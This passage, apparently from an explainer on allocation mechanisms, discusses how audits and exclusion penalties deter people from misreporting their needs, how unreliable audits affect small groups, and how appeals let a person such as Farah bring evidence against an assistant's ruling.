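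With *K* people, this method has an equilibrium in which the total loss from misreporting is at most *K*² points (25 for a group of five), however many rounds there are. The number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but this doesn't help a small group much. Suppose each of five people wins a fifth of the rounds, and at least one of them always values the resource at 0.5 or more. Under the published formula, the method then audits every winner whenever 1,040 or fewer rounds remain, or 20 years of weekly meetings.

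Permanent exclusion is also dangerous if audits are unreliable. A person who faces 20 independent audits, each with a 10% chance of wrongly finding a lie, has an 88% chance of failing at least one. Dai and colleagues extend their results to some kinds of imperfect audit, but a group of friends would probably want a milder penalty and a way to challenge the finding.

Audits work for resources whose use leaves a record. A computing service can check whether a job needed the machines requested for it, and a charity can check whether a food bank distributed what it requested. Dai and colleagues point out that when people's needs differ, a system can't use other people's reports to detect a lie, so it needs evidence about the individual.

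An appeal gives a person the chance to supply that evidence, though it takes time and means giving up some privacy. If the assistant dismisses Farah's complaint that the restaurant had nothing safe to eat, Farah can show the menu and a doctor's note about an allergy. If Farah complains only that the evening was miserable, the person who hears the appeal has no more evidence than the assistant had.
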